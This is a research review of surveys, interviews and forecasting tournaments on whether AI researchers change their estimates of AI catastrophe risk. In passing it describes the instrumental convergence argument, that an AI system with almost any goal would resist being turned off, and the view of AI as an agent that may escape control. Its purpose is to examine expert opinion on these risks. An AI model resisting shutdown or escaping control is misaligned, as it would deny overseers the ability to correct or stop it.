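Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are weak evidence of how many experts changed theirs. The two cases drew attention partly because both men were already famous, and newspapers have little reason to report that a researcher's views stayed the same. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, remained unconvinced, and Field cites him as an example of someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero.

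Coverage can also be extensive when only a small share of researchers change their minds. AI Impacts' 2023 mailing list had about 20,000 addresses. If 1% of those researchers had raised their risk estimate from 5% to 50%, that would be 200 people, enough to supply signatories for open letters and speakers for conference panels for years. The field's mean estimate would have risen by less than half a percentage point, and its median would not have changed.

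Researchers who publicly change their minds also describe their old views from memory. Someone who has just become alarmed may remember being less worried than they were, which makes the change seem larger. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with the 2016 respondents they contacted, because those respondents' earlier forecasts were on file.

### Familiarity with the arguments

If researchers were unworried only because they hadn't heard the case for AI risk, those who know it better should be more worried. Field's 2025 survey found this pattern, but given its details, selection remains a plausible explanation. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. Most were academics, so the sample comes largely from the broad field, but about 9% were AI safety researchers.

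Field measured respondents' familiarity with terms such as "scalable oversight", meaning ways to keep control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as their own survival. The more familiar respondents were with this idea, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated.

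On the information reading, researchers are confident that an AI system could be turned off, but become less confident when they hear why this might fail. The argument is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards.

Under the selection explanation, researchers were worried about AI before they learned the vocabulary of AI safety. A researcher who already doubts that an AI could simply be switched off reads about safety and learns its terms, while one who thinks the subject is silly stops after one article.

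The selection reading is more plausible than it might seem, because Field measured familiarity with terms, which is different from familiarity with the ideas behind them. Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term means. So some respondents held the view without knowing the term well, and familiarity with the term may partly reflect how much time someone spends with people who use it.

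The correlation is also small. It was −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The safety researchers could account for much of this correlation. On a five-point scale, their agreement that risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than everyone else's. Suppose they were also 1.5 points more familiar with the term, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.2. The correlation would then be about −0.15 even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's beliefs.

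Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning concepts. Unfamiliarity with machine learning could therefore lead some people to worry too much, just as unfamiliarity with safety research could lead others to worry too little. The correlations weakly support both explanations.

Field also describes two clusters of beliefs, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent that may escape control. People in different clusters may interpret the same paper differently.

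### Researchers who heard the arguments in person

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates gave AI researchers a much more thorough introduction to the arguments by interviewing 97 of them about the future of AI and its risks. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted work to NeurIPS or ICML, and five were recommended. Almost all of them therefore came from the broad field, which is rare in this kind of study.

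Gates put the arguments to the researchers one at a time. In one example, a company appoints an AI as chief executive and tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both in the same conversation.

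Of the 55 interviewees who accepted the argument, 30 had not heard of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Only 41% of all interviewees had heard of it, and they were only slightly more likely than the others to accept the argument. This suggests that many researchers had never had to consider the argument and had no settled objection to it.

Some interviewees were also unaware of recent progress in AI, and Gates's questions mentioned GPT-3. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AI able to replace all human jobs would never arrive also gave an estimate of when it might. In the transcripts the analysts checked, the estimate came later. These findings fit the idea that GPT-3 had not changed the field's timelines much by 2022 partly because many researchers had not paid attention to it.

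Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees. Of the 82 who replied, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These are impressive figures for one conversation, but they don't show how much anyone's beliefs changed. A "lasting effect" could be a small new doubt, or even a better reason to dismiss the arguments. The researchers were also answering the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group that had talked about something else.

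The Harvard event of March 2026 provided numbers that Gates's interviews lacked, but it included hardly any machine learning researchers. Nate Soares gave a short talk, followed by about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin also raised counterarguments, and then questions from the audience. Of the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares matched, only eight were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk.

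The audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, an increase of about 30% in the odds. The mean rose by 12 points among people who had previously heard a little about the subject, by 10 among those with moderate familiarity and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts because two of them lowered their answers. About 61% of the audience didn't change their answer.

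The form offered seven ranges instead of asking for a number, so these averages are rough. A move from "40–60%" to "60–80%" counts as a rise of 20 points, even if the person went from 59% to 61%. The question also told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both the before and after estimates. Since the initial mean was three times that of ESPAI's researchers in 2023, the study can't show how a sceptical researcher would have reacted.

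### Forecasters who argued for months

People who already have a considered view seem much harder to persuade, even with far more time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting dangers to humanity. One aim, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The forecasters worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

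The specialists and the superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. The team's earlier working paper, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes this as a puzzle, because the forecasters had exchanged millions of words and had good reasons to listen to each other.

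Karger and colleagues think this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, especially when a forecast can't be checked for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. This may be because their friends mostly share their worry, but the tournament didn't test that explanation.

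The tournament is only indirect evidence about machine learning researchers. Many of its experts specialised in other dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and just nine AI experts forecast a date for advanced AI. It also ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so the forecasters debated before seeing the evidence that changed the field's timelines.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version, the adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. The concerned participants ended at a median risk of 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, not much closer than they had started. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the small changes, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

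The participants were not typical of the broad field, or even of people who disagree about AI. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The institute recruited the concerned participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism community. It chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so it left out most of the people a good argument might have persuaded.

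Small changes in belief may also be normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in such projects on other subjects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

Despite their different risk estimates, the sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important fields before 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A researcher can therefore expect very capable AI this century and still put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 near zero, which makes it less surprising that the field's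 timelines changed but its risk estimates did not.

The two groups' risk estimates were also closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a large fall in population or well-being. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The concerned group's odds were about 1.6 times the sceptics' on this question, compared with about 200 times for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

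Six of the concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.
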